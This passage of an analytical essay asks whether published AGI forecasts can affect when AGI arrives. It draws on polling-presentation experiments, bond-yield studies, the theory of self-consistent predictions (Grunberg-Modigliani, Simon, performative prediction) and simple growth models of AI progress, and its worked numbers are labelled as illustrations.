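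In *Projecting Confidence* (2020), Westwood, Messing and Lelkes showed 4,151 Americans forecasts of an imaginary Senate race and randomly varied how they presented the same polling. Some people read that a candidate was expected to get 55% of the vote, and others that the candidate had an 87% chance of winning. On average, the first group thought the candidate would get 56.5% of the vote, and the second group thought 64.6%. Since the polling was the same, the difference came from the presentation. Something similar could happen with AGI if one forecaster publishes a median date of 2035 and another presents the same distribution as a 20% chance by 2029.

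In their second experiment, 1,171 people played five rounds of a voting game. Each player started with $15, belonged to one of two teams, and could pay $1 to vote. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before players decided whether to vote, the researchers showed them a predicted vote share and a chance of winning, both chosen at random. Voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval: 1.8 to 5.1) when the chance of winning was 20 points away from even, and by 6.9 points when it was 40 points away. The predicted vote share had no detectable effect.

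This is a clean measurement of a forecast effect, because the numbers contained no information about who would win. It also shows how an election forecast could make the favourite lose, if the favourite's supporters decide they needn't vote. Real elections may work differently. Westwood and colleagues note that telling people by telephone that a race was close increased turnout among those the callers reached, but postcards with a similar message had no detectable effect.

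They also describe an accident that came close to the economists' ideal of a spreadsheet error. At about 8:15 on the night of the 2018 US elections, FiveThirtyEight misread partial vote counts and gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives. The odds of a Republican victory on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds (the annual return a buyer can expect at the current price) briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders seem to have reacted to the mistaken forecast, although some may have misread the partial counts themselves.

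### Do interest rates contain a forecast of AGI?

Bond prices could also reveal whether investors believe AGI is near. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish made this argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, and developed it in the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). They consider AI that either greatly speeds up economic growth or drives humanity extinct. If people expect to be much richer in twenty years, they have less reason to save now. If they expect to be dead, they also have less reason to save. Lenders then demand a higher interest rate either way. A simplified version of the standard formula is

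*r = ρ + δ + γg*

Here *r* is the interest rate after inflation, *ρ* is people's ordinary impatience, *δ* is the yearly chance of an extreme outcome that makes savings worthless, and *g* is the expected growth of consumption. *γ* measures how quickly extra money loses value as a person gets richer. With *ρ* at 1%, *γ* at 1, growth of 2% and no extinction risk, the interest rate is 3%. If expected growth rises to 10%, the rate rises to 11%. Adding a 5% yearly risk of extinction raises it to 16%.

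Interest rates over 30 to 50 years were far lower than that. The post concluded that either AI of this kind was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. If the argument is right, forecasts of AGI within a few years had hardly changed bond investors' beliefs, which is the first step by which a forecast could affect when AGI arrives. In an interview recorded in March 2026, Halperin was still trying to explain why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

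Bond investors seem to react to AI, but in the opposite direction from what this theory predicts. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or xAI released an important model. Long-term US bond yields fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

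The researchers compared the yield changes around releases with those around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates, keeping the same number of dates in each year. For the 15 trading days on either side of a release, changes this extreme would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the many bonds tested. For 30 days on either side, the figure was 13%. Correcting for the choice between the two periods raises the 4% to about 8%, so the result is suggestive but could still be luck.

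Andrews and Farboodi then classified each release by how the median Metaculus forecast for AGI moved around its date. The forecast moved earlier for 17 releases and later for the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the releases where it moved earlier.

The study measures a reaction to AI news and uses Metaculus only to sort that news, so it doesn't show that Metaculus moves the bond market. A new model can impress Metaculus users and bond traders separately, so forecasts and yields could move together even if neither group follows the other. Yields also tended to start falling up to 10 or 15 trading days before a release. Some outsiders had already used the models by then, and METR, for example, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 a week early.

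The fall in yields is also hard to interpret. If *γ* is 2, then by the formula a fall of 0.098 percentage points corresponds to a drop of 0.049 points in expected annual growth, or a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome. It would be strange for investors to expect slower growth, or to worry less about extinction, because AI had improved faster than they thought.

Several economists have tried to explain the fall differently:

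- Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) presents a model in which investors differ from one another. Safe interest rates drop to nearly zero even though growth rises from 2% to 11%. Andrews and Farboodi describe how this can happen if AI shifts wealth towards people who own risky assets, leaving the people who buy safe bonds poorer.
- Howard Kung and James Paron, whose work The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* discusses, connect the fall with government debt. If AI improves the government's finances, its bonds become safer and investors accept a lower return.
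- Wealthy people may receive most of the gains from AI and save a large part of them, which would increase demand for safe bonds.

In a follow-up study, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), Andrews and Farboodi report that yields fell around releases of models that companies kept to themselves but rose around releases of models that anyone could download. This might mean that investors care about who will profit from AI as well as how good it is. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025) presents another model in which expecting transformative AI should raise interest rates before it arrives, as Chow and colleagues also argue. Because reasonable models predict both higher and lower rates, low interest rates are weak evidence about whether investors believe AGI is near, and they can't be used to tell whether a published forecast changed anyone's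 mind.

### The Citrini scenario

In February 2026, Citrini Research, a small firm that publishes investment analysis, published a fictional report dated June 2028. In it, AI agents have replaced so many office workers that unemployment has passed 10% and the stock market has crashed. Citrini called it a scenario, not a prediction. On the next trading day, shares in several companies named in the report, including DoorDash and American Express, fell, and the financial press attributed much of the fall to the scenario.

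If the press was right, this is a better example of a forecast effect than the bond yields. The scenario contained almost no new evidence about AI, so investors who sold because of it were reacting to the story itself or to the expectation that others would sell. But President Trump had announced new tariffs that weekend, and on the same day Anthropic advertised a tool for updating old business software, which hurt IBM's shares. Investors had also been selling software companies for weeks because they feared AI. A careful study would compare the companies Citrini named with similar companies it didn't name, and check whether the gap between them lasted.

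### From a price to a date

Even a clear effect on prices wouldn't show that a forecast had changed when AGI arrives. When one investor sells DoorDash shares to another, no AI company gains or loses money. An AI company's own share price matters more, but mainly when the company is selling new shares. For example, if a frightening forecast had cut the share price by 10% at Anthropic's November listing, the company would have raised about $8 billion less for the same number of shares.

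Changes in bond yields matter even less. If Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft had borrowed the whole $725 billion they planned to invest in 2026, a yield 0.1 percentage points lower would have saved them $725 million a year, or a thousandth of the total. They could buy a few more chips with that, but the effect on the date of AGI would be too small to notice.

### A study that researchers could run

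Researchers could measure part of the effect directly by showing forecasts to randomly chosen investors and officials. The forecasts should be real, so that nobody is deceived, and should concern the same milestone. A suitable pair would be two forecasts from November, in which Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at more than 50% and Ege Erdil put it at about 20%.

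Everyone in the study would read the same summary of the evidence, including METR's findings at Anthropic. A third would read nothing else, a third would also read Kokotajlo's forecast, and a third would also read Erdil's. They would then give their own probability and make a decision with real consequences. Each investor might divide $10,000 between a fund that builds data centres and an ordinary index fund, and the researchers would carry out a few randomly selected choices. Officials could choose which expert briefings to attend. Comparing people who saw a forecast with people who saw only the evidence would test whether forecasts affect people's probabilities and decisions beyond the effect of the evidence they report.

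Smaller effects take more people to detect. For a standard test to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, each group needs about 16/*d*² people, where *d* is the difference between the groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. A *d* of 0.2 requires 400 people per group, or 1,200 across three groups. A *d* of 0.1 requires 1,600 per group, which would be hard to find among professional investors and probably impossible among senior officials.

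Economists have done something similar with inflation. The Bank of Italy has regularly told a random selection of companies the latest inflation rate as part of a survey. Olivier Coibion, Yuriy Gorodnichenko and Tiziano Ropele found that this changed managers' inflation expectations and, in turn, their companies' prices, borrowing and hiring. Managers could have looked up the rate for free, which suggests that even public information can change decisions when someone shows it to a busy person.

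An AGI version could estimate the first two links in the chain. If people who saw Kokotajlo's forecast gave a probability 10 percentage points higher than people who saw Erdil's, and put 3 percentage points more of their money into data centres, then each extra point of probability would raise the share invested by about 0.3 points. This version wouldn't measure the third link, which is how much sooner AGI arrives if companies spend more.

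A randomized trial would also leave out the people who matter most. A few dozen executives and officials decide how much computing power the leading laboratories get. They are far too few for a trial, and they have better information than any public forecaster. Participants would have heard forecasts of AGI for years, so the trial would measure the effect of hearing one more, rather than an effect like the one Kurzweil's book had on Shane Legg in 2001.

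A private survey also can't capture how investors react when they know others have read the same forecast. Salganik and Watts could study this kind of reaction because each version of their website had its own users. Studying it for AGI forecasts would take several separate economies, each with its own forecasts and AI companies.

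## Can a published forecast be correct if people act on it?

Suppose a forecaster knew exactly how investors, engineers and officials would react to every possible date for AGI. Publishing a correct date could still be hard. If the forecaster works out that AGI will arrive in 16 years and announces it, people might react in ways that make it arrive in 14. Announcing 14 instead would cause a different reaction, and perhaps a different arrival date.

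In a 1928 book on economic forecasting, the Austrian economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast people widely accept sets off reactions that make it fail. If economists predict a high price for wheat, for example, farmers plant more of it and the price falls. Morgenstern compared the problem to a chase in a Sherlock Holmes story, in which Holmes takes a train to Dover to escape Professor Moriarty. If Holmes expects Moriarty to be waiting at Dover, he should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty may expect that and wait at the earlier station, in which case Holmes should stay on the train, and so on without end.

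Holmes has to choose one station or the other, but a wheat price can take any value in between. If a forecast of £10 a sack leads to a price of £6, and a forecast of £6 leads to a price of £10, then a forecast of £8 may well lead to a price of £8.

### Why some forecast is correct

Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, turned this idea into a proof about market prices. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon published a similar proof about election polls the same year.

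To apply their result to AGI, let *F* be the number of years to AGI that a forecaster publishes, and *R(F)* the number of years AGI then takes to arrive. *R* no longer stands for resources but for the reaction function, which gives the outcome that follows each possible forecast. A forecast is self-consistent if *R(F) = F*. Mathematicians call such an *F* a fixed point of *R*.

The proof needs two conditions. *R* must be bounded, so suppose AGI takes between 0 and 100 years whatever anyone publishes. *R* must also be continuous, which means that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes by a tiny amount. Then:

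1. If the forecaster publishes 0 years, AGI arrives in 0 years or more, so the forecast is either correct or too early.
2. If the forecaster publishes 100 years, AGI arrives in 100 years or less, so the forecast is either correct or too late.
3. As the published number rises gradually from 0 to 100, the gap *R(F) − F* therefore goes from zero or above to zero or below. Since *R* has no jumps, the gap must equal zero somewhere on the way.
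4. At that point *R(F) = F*, and the forecast is correct.

Grunberg and Modigliani, like Simon, used Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a more general result that also covers forecasts made up of several numbers, such as dates for several milestones.

The proof fails without an upper limit. Suppose every forecast makes people relax a little, so AGI always arrives one year later than the published date. Then *R(F) = F + 1*, which is continuous, but no forecast is correct. AGI might also never arrive, in which case there is no number of years to publish.

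### Publishing again after people react

Suppose that AGI arrives in *R = 6 + 0.5F* years, where *F* is the number of years people expect it to take. If nobody publishes a forecast, people assume 20 years, and AGI arrives in 16. A forecaster who works this out and publishes 16 will be wrong, because people who had assumed 20 years now hurry, and AGI arrives in 14. Only a forecast of 12 is correct, since 6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12.

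The reaction function's slope of 0.5 means that publishing a date one year earlier brings AGI half a year closer. The chain of sensitivities also gives 0.5 when all three links are strong. The problem that worried Morgenstern matters only if people react strongly. With the invented figures for readers who had already made up their minds, the chain gave a slope of only 0.02. Under *R = 15.6 + 0.02F*, AGI still arrives in 16 years if no forecast is published, but a forecaster who publishes 16 is wrong by only about a month.

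People might instead slow down when they read a near date. If *R = 18 − 0.5F*, publishing 6 gives 15 years, and publishing 15 gives 10.5. Again, only 12 is correct. But here AGI would arrive in 8 years if no forecast were published, so the correct forecast delays it by four years, whereas with *R = 6 + 0.5F* the correct forecast brought it forward by four.

A forecaster could look for the correct number of years until AGI by publishing a forecast, replacing it with the number of years that forecast would have led to, and repeating the process. For simplicity, suppose all the forecasts come out within a few days, so that they all count years from the same date.

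| Forecast | *R = 6 + 0.5F* | *R = 18 − 0.5F* | *R = 30 − 1.5F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 16 | 6 | 10 |
| 2nd | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| 3rd | 13 | 10.5 | 7.5 |
| 4th | 12.5 | 12.75 | 18.75 |
| 5th | 12.25 | 11.6 | 1.9 |
| 6th | 12.1 | 12.2 | 27.2 |

The correct forecast is 12 in every column, but only the first two sequences approach it. Each round multiplies the distance from 12 by the slope. A slope of 0.5 or −0.5 halves the distance, while a slope of −1.5 increases it by half. With a straight-line reaction function, a forecaster who keeps correcting the last mistake will approach the correct forecast only if the slope is between −1 and 1. A correct forecast can therefore exist even when this method doesn't lead to it.

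Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, extended this to computer models that learn from data. One of their examples is a bank that predicts which borrowers will default. It charges risky applicants a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. When the bank retrains its model on the new data, it makes different predictions and changes the outcomes again. They proved that retraining settles on a single stable model if

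*ε < γ / β*

Here *ε* measures how far outcomes can move when the model changes by one unit. The other two numbers describe the bank's error measure. *γ* is its minimum curvature, so a higher value means that it picks out the best model more sharply, and *β* limits how abruptly its slope can change. If the forecast is a single number and the forecaster uses squared error, *γ* and *β* are equal, so the condition is that *ε* is below 1, as in the table. Perdomo and colleagues also constructed cases where retraining never settles when *ε* is at or above *γ/β*. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of later work, adds that even when all the conditions hold, retraining only approaches the stable model, so in practice people stop once the changes are small enough.

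A bank can retrain its model whenever it has new data on repayments. AGI forecasters also revise their dates every few months, but they can't see the full effect of one forecast before publishing the next. They learn the final error only when AGI arrives, which is too late to update. They would have to calculate the rounds instead, using an estimate of *R*. Perdomo and colleagues also assume that the same prediction always causes the same reaction. But a forecast of AGI in 12 years would cause a different reaction in 2026 than in 2010, when almost nobody would fund the work.

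### Two correct dates, or none

Reactions to forecasts may be abrupt. Suppose forecasts of 10 years or less start an investment boom, after which AGI takes 8 years, while longer forecasts leave investors uninterested and AGI takes 25. Forecasts of 8 and 25 years are then both correct. The 1954 proof doesn't apply here because the outcome jumps at 10 years, so its conditions are sufficient for a correct forecast to exist, but not necessary.

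Forecasters who start with a guess of 9 years and keep updating end up at 8, while those who start with 11 end up at 25. Either forecast would come true if published, so forecasters can't choose between them on accuracy alone.

A gradual boom would add a third correct forecast. Suppose *R* rises in a straight line from 8 to 25 years as the forecast goes from 9 to 11 years. A forecast of about 9.1 years is then also correct, but a small error grows if each result is published as the next forecast. Publishing 9.3 years leads to arrival in about 10.6, publishing 10.6 leads to about 21, and publishing 21 leads to 25.

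Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, explains such cases by how people respond to one another. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors in a bank run, while "hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road because they expect a traffic jam. Anthropic took a tracker's position in June 2026, when it said it would slow down only if its rivals did. If all the leading companies took this position, either "everyone will slow down" or "nobody will slow down" could be a correct forecast. In Palacio-Vera's model, a forecaster mainly needs credibility to make a correct public prediction, and one whom every tracker believes can do so even where a correct private prediction was impossible.

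There may also be no correct date to publish. Suppose any forecast below 5 years frightens governments into a pause, so that AGI takes 12 years, while any other forecast causes no pause and AGI takes 4. AGI then takes 12 years if the forecast is 4, and 4 years if the forecast is 12. No other forecast is correct either, so Morgenstern would have been right about this case. The best available forecast is 5 years, which doesn't cause a pause and is wrong by one year, while any lower forecast is wrong by more than seven.

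### Probabilities instead of dates

The forecaster can sometimes solve this problem by publishing a probability. Let *q* be the published probability that AGI arrives in 4 years rather than 12, and let *s(q)* be the chance that governments pause after reading it. AGI arrives in 4 years only if they don't pause, so the forecast is correct when

*q = 1 − s(q)*

Suppose the chance of a pause rises smoothly with the published probability *q*, with *s(q) = 0.8q*. Then the correct forecast is *q* = 1/1.8, or about 56%. Publishing it creates a 44% chance of a pause, which leaves a 56% chance that AGI arrives in 4 years. The 1954 proof also applies here, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. It holds even if AGI may never arrive, since the forecaster can give that possibility its own probability.

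This solution depends on governments reacting smoothly to the forecast. If they had a fixed rule to pause whenever the published probability was above 50%, no published forecast could be correct. A forecast of 50% or less would make AGI in 4 years certain, and a higher one would make it impossible. Real governments probably don't react this mechanically. A parliament has hundreds of members with different views, and a scandal or an election can decide a close vote, so a slightly higher forecast should make a pause only slightly more likely.

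The forecaster may also not know the rule. Suppose governments will pause if the forecast exceeds some threshold, and the forecaster thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100%. To the forecaster, the chance of a pause is then *q*, and the self-consistent forecast is 50%. An official who knew the threshold was 40% would know that a pause was coming, but the 50% forecast would still be an honest statement of what the forecaster knew.

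Morgenstern later solved Holmes's problem with the mathematician John von Neumann. In their 1944 book on game theory, they had Holmes and Moriarty choose their stations at random. With the values they gave each outcome, Holmes should get off early 60% of the time and Moriarty go to Dover 60% of the time. Neither Holmes nor Moriarty can then do better by changing his odds, even if he knows the other's.

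In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) notes that Simon, Grunberg and Modigliani proved that a correct forecast exists but didn't explain how to find one efficiently. Perdomo proved that a forecaster who makes many randomized forecasts and sees the results can learn to be right on average. The forecaster doesn't need to know how people react, and the result holds even if a small change in the forecast abruptly changes their reactions.

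Under the fixed 50% rule, for example, the forecaster could toss a coin and publish either 49% or 51%. After 49%, AGI would always arrive in 4 years, and after 51% it never would. Over many similar cases, the forecasts would average 50% and half the events would happen. Anyone who treated 49% and 51% as practically the same would find nothing wrong with the forecasts, although each would be about 50 percentage points away from the true chance.

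AGI will arrive only once, which makes this method hard to use. Under one version of Perdomo's guarantee, forecasters need about 6,300 resolved forecasts to be 95% sure that the average forecast will be within 10 percentage points of the average outcome. The guarantee covers the worst case, so fewer might be enough, but one is far too few. Forecasters could practise on smaller events, such as test scores or company revenue, if people react to those forecasts much as they react to AGI forecasts.

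### The most accurate forecast can be a false one

In the pause example, no correct date exists, so the forecaster gets closest by publishing 5 years, knowing it is wrong. Even when a correct forecast exists, a false one can be the most accurate on average. Perdomo and colleagues call a forecast performatively stable if no other forecast would better fit the world that results from publishing it. They call it performatively optimal if it has the smallest average error when each forecast is judged in the world it would create.

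They illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a version with invented numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time if the published forecast is 50%, and the chance of heads rises by 2 points for every 10 points the forecast rises above that. A forecast of 75% is stable because it makes the chance of heads exactly 75%. But the optimal forecast is about 83%, which makes the chance of heads only about 77%. That forecast is more than 6 points too high, but publishing it makes the coin more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183.

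The gain is small because the coin reacts only weakly to the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, under their conditions, the stable and optimal forecasts differ by at most an amount proportional to *ε*. If published forecasts barely affect when AGI arrives, a forecaster can ignore the difference.

Perdomo proved that if people react strongly to forecasts, the self-consistent forecast can be the least accurate. Suppose the probability that AGI arrives within ten years is 5 percentage points plus nine-tenths of the published probability. Only a forecast of 50% matches the probability it produces, and its average squared error is 0.25, the worst possible here. If the forecaster announces that AGI certainly won't arrive, funders give up and the chance falls to 5%, while announcing that it certainly will raises the chance to 95%. Either announcement has an average squared error of only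 0.05. Proper scoring rules normally reward honest probabilities, but they can fail here because a forecaster who cares only about a small error has reason to push the world to one extreme or the other.

### Can a continuous curve describe a decision?

In 1982, the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables in his proof, and that mathematics alone cannot establish facts about society. He also thought the proof was unnecessary, because pollsters had already published correct election forecasts. Simon replied to his critics in the philosophy journal *Inquiry* that year and returned to the subject in *On the possibility of accurate public prediction* (1997).

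Votes are whole numbers, so Aubert was right that a real election doesn't strictly fit the proof, but an approximate version still holds. Suppose a town has 10,000 voters, and adding one vote to a candidate's forecast changes that candidate's result by at most three votes. As the forecast rises from 0 to 10,000 one vote at a time, the gap (the result minus the forecast) changes by at most four votes at each step. The gap starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Even if it jumps over zero, it must be within two votes of zero on one side of the jump. Some forecast is therefore correct to within two votes.

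This approximation works because no single voter matters much. In a letter to *Times Higher Education* titled *In short*, Barrow (1998) objected that Brouwer's theorem "simply cannot be applied to discrete systems like choices". He was replying to Steven Durlauf, who had reviewed his book *Impossibility* and thought that this complaint missed the point about self-consistent predictions. Durlauf was more persuasive about elections. But Barrow's objection is much stronger for AGI than for elections, because a president or a few chief executives could decide whether to pause, and a partial pause may not be possible. Forecasting a probability overcomes this objection only if the chance of a pause changes smoothly with the forecast.

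Aubert's complaint about facts is fair, but it doesn't refute the theorem, which is conditional. A correct forecast exists if people's reactions are bounded and continuous, and whether they are is a factual question about how people behave. *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem* (1982) similarly argues that Simon's real burden of proof concerned society rather than mathematics. The success of election polls doesn't settle the matter for AGI, because pollsters can learn how voters behave from thousands of past elections, while nobody has ever forecast the arrival of AGI and then seen it arrive.

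A correct forecast can also fail to exist in a well-behaved economy. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) models many connected markets under uncertainty. In this model, there might be no statistically correct public prediction unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data.

### What the forecaster would have to know

A correct forecast is of little use if nobody can calculate it. Palacio-Vera points out that the forecaster would have to know the whole reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast.

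In the example with *R = 6 + 0.5F*, the forecaster publishes 12 because everyone will accept it. Suppose readers instead move only halfway from their original 20 years towards the published number. They then believe 16, and AGI arrives in 14 years, so the forecast is wrong by two years. If the forecaster had ignored readers' reactions and published 16, they would have believed 18 and AGI would have arrived in 15 years, an error of one year. If nobody had believed the forecaster, AGI would have arrived in 16 years, so 16 would have been exactly right and 12 would have been wrong by four. Correcting for readers' reactions can therefore produce a larger error than ignoring them if the forecaster overestimates how much people listen. Nobody has measured how much people listen to AGI forecasts, so a large correction would be hard to justify.

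Forecast errors can also keep a system from settling. Palacio-Vera describes a 1964 study of farm prices by the economist K. W. Rothschild, in which farmers decide how much to plant before they know the price. If the market was stable to begin with, the price swung less and less under perfect public forecasts until it reached equilibrium, but it never reached equilibrium under imperfect ones.

Palacio-Vera's own model is more encouraging when enough people are hermits. Its actors revise their expectations after each mistake, and their reactions return the outcome to a stable equilibrium. A forecaster who can make a correct private prediction can then also make a correct public one, without knowing how many people will believe it. While AGI is still some years off, AI companies and governments can learn from mistaken expectations in this way, for example when sales fall short of what investors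 expected, but they can't learn from a mistaken date for AGI itself in time to change when it arrives.

### Popper's objection

Karl Popper's best-known argument against predicting history would apply even to a forecast that nobody read. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that scientific methods cannot predict what people will only discover later. He concluded that they cannot predict the future course of history either. The argument seems to apply to AGI, because if AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had, no forecaster can describe that idea today.

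A forecaster can estimate when a discovery will come without being able to describe it. Shane Legg guessed how long it would take to find a cortex-like algorithm without knowing what the algorithm would be, and OpenAI predicted GPT-4's loss without being able to predict everything the model would learn. A research manager can estimate how many of next year's experiments will succeed without knowing which ones.

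All these estimates assume that an old pattern will continue, and Popper warned against treating a trend as a law. In *The same old historicism, now on AI*, Perone (2017) applies Popper's criticism to Ray Kurzweil's predictions of a technological singularity. Perone doesn't object to people making such predictions, but he denies that exponential curves make them scientific. His criticism works well against anyone who presents a date as the inevitable result of a curve, but less well against a forecaster who gives a wide range of dates and explains which evidence would change it.

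Popper's argument is strongest if AGI needs several ideas nobody has had yet, and weaker if companies can build it mostly with more computing power and small improvements to existing methods. Popper accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under stated conditions, so someone could accept his argument and still forecast how much sooner investors would build data centres if they believed AGI would arrive by a certain date.

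According to Palacio-Vera, Grunberg and Modigliani concluded that the main difficulties of predicting social events are "those of private predictions". AGI seems to fit that conclusion. Even in the example where all the links are strong, accounting for readers' reactions shortens the forecast by only four years, from 16 to 12. Forecasters in 2026 disagreed by much more than that, even after adjusting for their different definitions of AGI.

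## What happens when growth models include expectations?

The examples of self-consistent forecasts relied on an assumption about how far the date of AGI moves when people change their expectations. Growth models can replace part of that assumption, because they describe how staff and computing power turn into better AI. Most include much less detail about the earlier step, in which people decide how much to spend.

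Economists call a quantity endogenous if its value follows from other quantities in the model, and exogenous if the modeller sets it. AI growth models make capability endogenous, but they differ in how they treat spending, and therefore in how large a role expectations can play.

### The basic model of an intelligence explosion

The simplest model has one equation:

*dA/dt = kA^(1+φ)*

Here *A* is how capable AI is and *dA/dt* is how fast it improves. The number *k* stands for the staff, computing power and other resources that people put into research. The exponent *φ* measures how strongly better AI speeds up its own improvement.

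If *φ* is zero, capability grows by the same percentage every year and never becomes infinite. If *φ* is negative, the percentage falls over time. If *φ* is positive, the percentage rises as AI improves, and capability reaches infinity on a definite date. To find the date, divide both sides by *A^(1+φ)* and add up the changes from today's capability, *A₀*:

*A₀^–φ − A^–φ = φkt*

As *A* grows without limit, *A^–φ* shrinks to zero. The time left is therefore

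*T = 1 / (φkA₀^φ)*

Suppose *A₀* is 1, *φ* is 0.5 and *k* is 0.2 per year. Then *T* is ten years. Capability takes 2.9 years to double, then 2.1 years to double again, then 1.5 years. Each doubling takes about 71% as long as the one before. AI reaches 100 times its starting capability after nine years and 10,000 times its starting capability about eleven months later.

Sandberg argues in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a model that goes to infinity can still describe growth well for a while, even if some force outside the model stops growth before then. He also notes that economists have usually chosen equations that rule out explosive growth because they consider it unrealistic. The sign of *φ* is therefore partly the modeller's choice, and there isn't much data to settle it.

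### How much time does extra research save?

Since *k* is in the denominator, raising it by 10% divides the remaining time by 1.1, a cut of about 9%. An explosion ten years away would come about eleven months sooner, and one a year away would come about one month sooner. The time to reach any fixed level of capability, such as AGI, falls by the same percentage, even if *φ* is zero or negative.

This illustration assumes that *k* jumps immediately, stays higher, and would otherwise have remained constant. It also assumes that 10% more research input raises *k* by the full 10%, which depends on what the input is. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) separates the inputs:

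*dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)*

*S* is how efficiently software uses computing power, *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power, and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. When AI does half the tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which is like having twice as many people. The exponent *β* measures how much harder software becomes to improve as it gets better.

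With the values METR considers plausible, *α* lies between about 0.1 and 0.35. Hiring 10% more researchers then speeds up progress by only 1–3%, because they have to share the same computers. With ten years to go and everything else constant, that saves one to four months. If computing power also increases by 10%, progress speeds up by 8–10%, close to the simple assumption.

A bigger problem is that research inputs are already growing very fast. METR's model has total computing power growing 2.6-fold a year until 2029. If *k* grew at that rate anyway, raising it by a further 10% would bring forward an arrival date ten years away by only about five weeks. Most of the research would happen in the last year or two, and without the extra money, companies would reach the same level of *k* five weeks later.

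A model with a fixed compute threshold makes this easier to see. Suppose AGI arrives once a company can train a model with some particular amount of computation. Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. At fivefold growth, multiplying training compute by *m* saves

*log m / log 5* years

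A one-off doubling of compute therefore brings AGI forward by 0.43 years, or about five months, and a 10% increase brings it forward by about three weeks. The gain is the same whether AGI was two years away or ten. Both figures assume that compute stays higher by the same proportion at every later date. If companies buy next year's chips early and then buy fewer, the gain disappears unless they reach the threshold while they still have the extra compute.

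Investors' beliefs have more influence on when AGI arrives if progress is slow, because extra computing power then saves more time. In METR's model, where software improves along with computing power, the two combined grow about 13-fold a year, and doubling computing power brings AGI forward by only about three months. But if growth in computing power had slowed to 25% a year, as the same model assumes for the late 2050s, a doubling could bring AGI forward by about three years.

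*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) adds a reason why computing power might matter more than the threshold calculation suggests. In its model, researchers need computing power for the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in computing power eventually slows progress in algorithms too.

If everyone paused AI development for a year and no chips or ideas accumulated in the meantime, AGI would arrive a year later, whether it had been one year away or ten. The delay would usually be shorter, because factories would keep making chips and researchers would keep having ideas. For example, training compute might have grown fivefold during the year without a pause, but companies might come out of the pause able to train with 2.2 times as much as before. That is half a year's normal growth, so the pause would have set them back six months.

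| Change | AGI ten years away | AGI one year away |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more research, inputs otherwise constant | 11 months sooner | 1 month sooner |
| 10% more research, inputs already growing 2.6-fold a year | 5 weeks sooner | 3 weeks sooner |
| 10% more training compute, fixed threshold, fivefold growth | 3 weeks sooner | 3 weeks sooner |
| One-year pause by everyone | up to 1 year later | up to 1 year later |

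These figures are illustrations, not estimates, but they quantify the earlier point that a near date weakens a forecast's ability to speed AI up more than its ability to slow AI down. If inputs are otherwise constant and AGI is one year away, a three-month pause would cancel the effect of a one-third increase in research.

They also help to judge the invented figures at the start. The example in which every link is strong assumed that 1% more spending brings AGI forward by 0.1 years. That is about right if AGI is ten years away and research inputs are otherwise constant. If the threshold is fixed and inputs grow fivefold a year, the figure is about 0.006 years, or two days.

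### Davidson: investors wake up

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, estimated how long it would take to go from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. He measured progress in effective compute, the money spent on the largest training run multiplied by the computation a dollar buys and by the quality of the software. His best guess was that full automation would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as 20% automation. In his model, human investment and AI's own contribution to research both raise effective compute, and the median simulation went from 20% to full automation in about three years.

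In the model, investment speeds up when people "wake up" to what AI is worth. Davidson set the wake-up at the point where AI can readily automate 6% of tasks, weighted by economic value. Spending on hardware research grows by about 4% a year before the wake-up and about 17% a year afterwards. The number of people working on software grows by about 20% a year before it and 25% afterwards. The share of the world's AI chips used in the largest training run triples every year until it reaches a cap.

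Davidson suggested that AI companies might reinvest their revenue, or that impressive demonstrations might attract outside money, but he didn't model either in detail. Investors in his model respond to what AI can already do, and published forecasts don't affect them. A modeller could include forecasts by letting them change the date of the wake-up, when spending starts to grow faster. At Davidson's growth rates, a wake-up one year earlier would make hardware research about 14% larger and software research about 5% larger in later years, until spending reached its limits. The share of chips in the largest run would also start tripling sooner, but this would matter less if the share would have reached its cap before AGI anyway.

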